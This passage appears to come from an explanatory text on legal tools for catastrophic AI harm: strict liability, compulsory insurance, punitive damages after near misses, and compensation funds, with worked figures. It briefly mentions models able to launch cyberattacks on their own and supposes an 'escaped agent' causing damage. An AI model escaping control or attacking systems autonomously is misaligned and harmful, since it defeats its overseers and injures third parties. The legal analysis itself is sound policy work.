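Strict liability would remove the need to prove fault or a defect. A 2025 study for the European Parliament recommends it for high-risk AI systems, according to Inside Privacy's *European Parliament Study Recommends Strict Liability Regime for High-Risk AI Systems*. Stanciuc reports that OpenAI's chief executive has suggested a liability framework for companies whose models can carry out cyberattacks on their own. The main objection to strict liability is that developers would pay for harm from causes they could not control, such as the software firm's failure to give Heron a list of medicines. They might then refuse to serve hospitals. Strict liability is easier to defend where the developer controls the danger, as in its own tests. Claimants would still have to prove causation,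 and strict liability would not help a company pay for a disaster.

Compulsory insurance addresses the shortage of money. If the developer in the example had to carry $20 billion of cover, the safeguard would reduce the insurer's expected payout by

0.5% × $20 billion = $100 million,

which is twice its cost. The insurer could demand the safeguard or offer a lower premium for it. But insurers set premiums largely from past losses, and AI has not yet caused a catastrophe from which they could learn. Monoculture makes this harder, because one fault in a popular model could lead thousands of policyholders to claim at once.

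The law professor Gabriel Weil proposes in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts award punitive damages, meaning damages beyond compensation, after near misses. The company would then pay for a risk while it still has the money. If an escaped agent caused $1 million of damage and the court found that the incident had a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $100 billion, the court could add $100 million to the award. The main difficulty is estimating the risk, because experts cannot agree how to validate such estimates and a jury would have to choose between them. American courts also rarely uphold punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation, and in this example they would be 100 times the compensation.

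A compensation fund could pay victims without requiring them to sue a particular company. The Product Liability Directive lets member states use one when there is no liable company or it cannot pay, preferably without public money. A fund could also pay all 500 patients 40% of their losses, which would avoid the all-or-nothing result in court. However, if every developer contributes the same amount, a careful company pays as much as a careless one and has less reason to remain careful. Charging riskier companies more would restore that incentive, but the fund would need the risk estimates that insurers lack.
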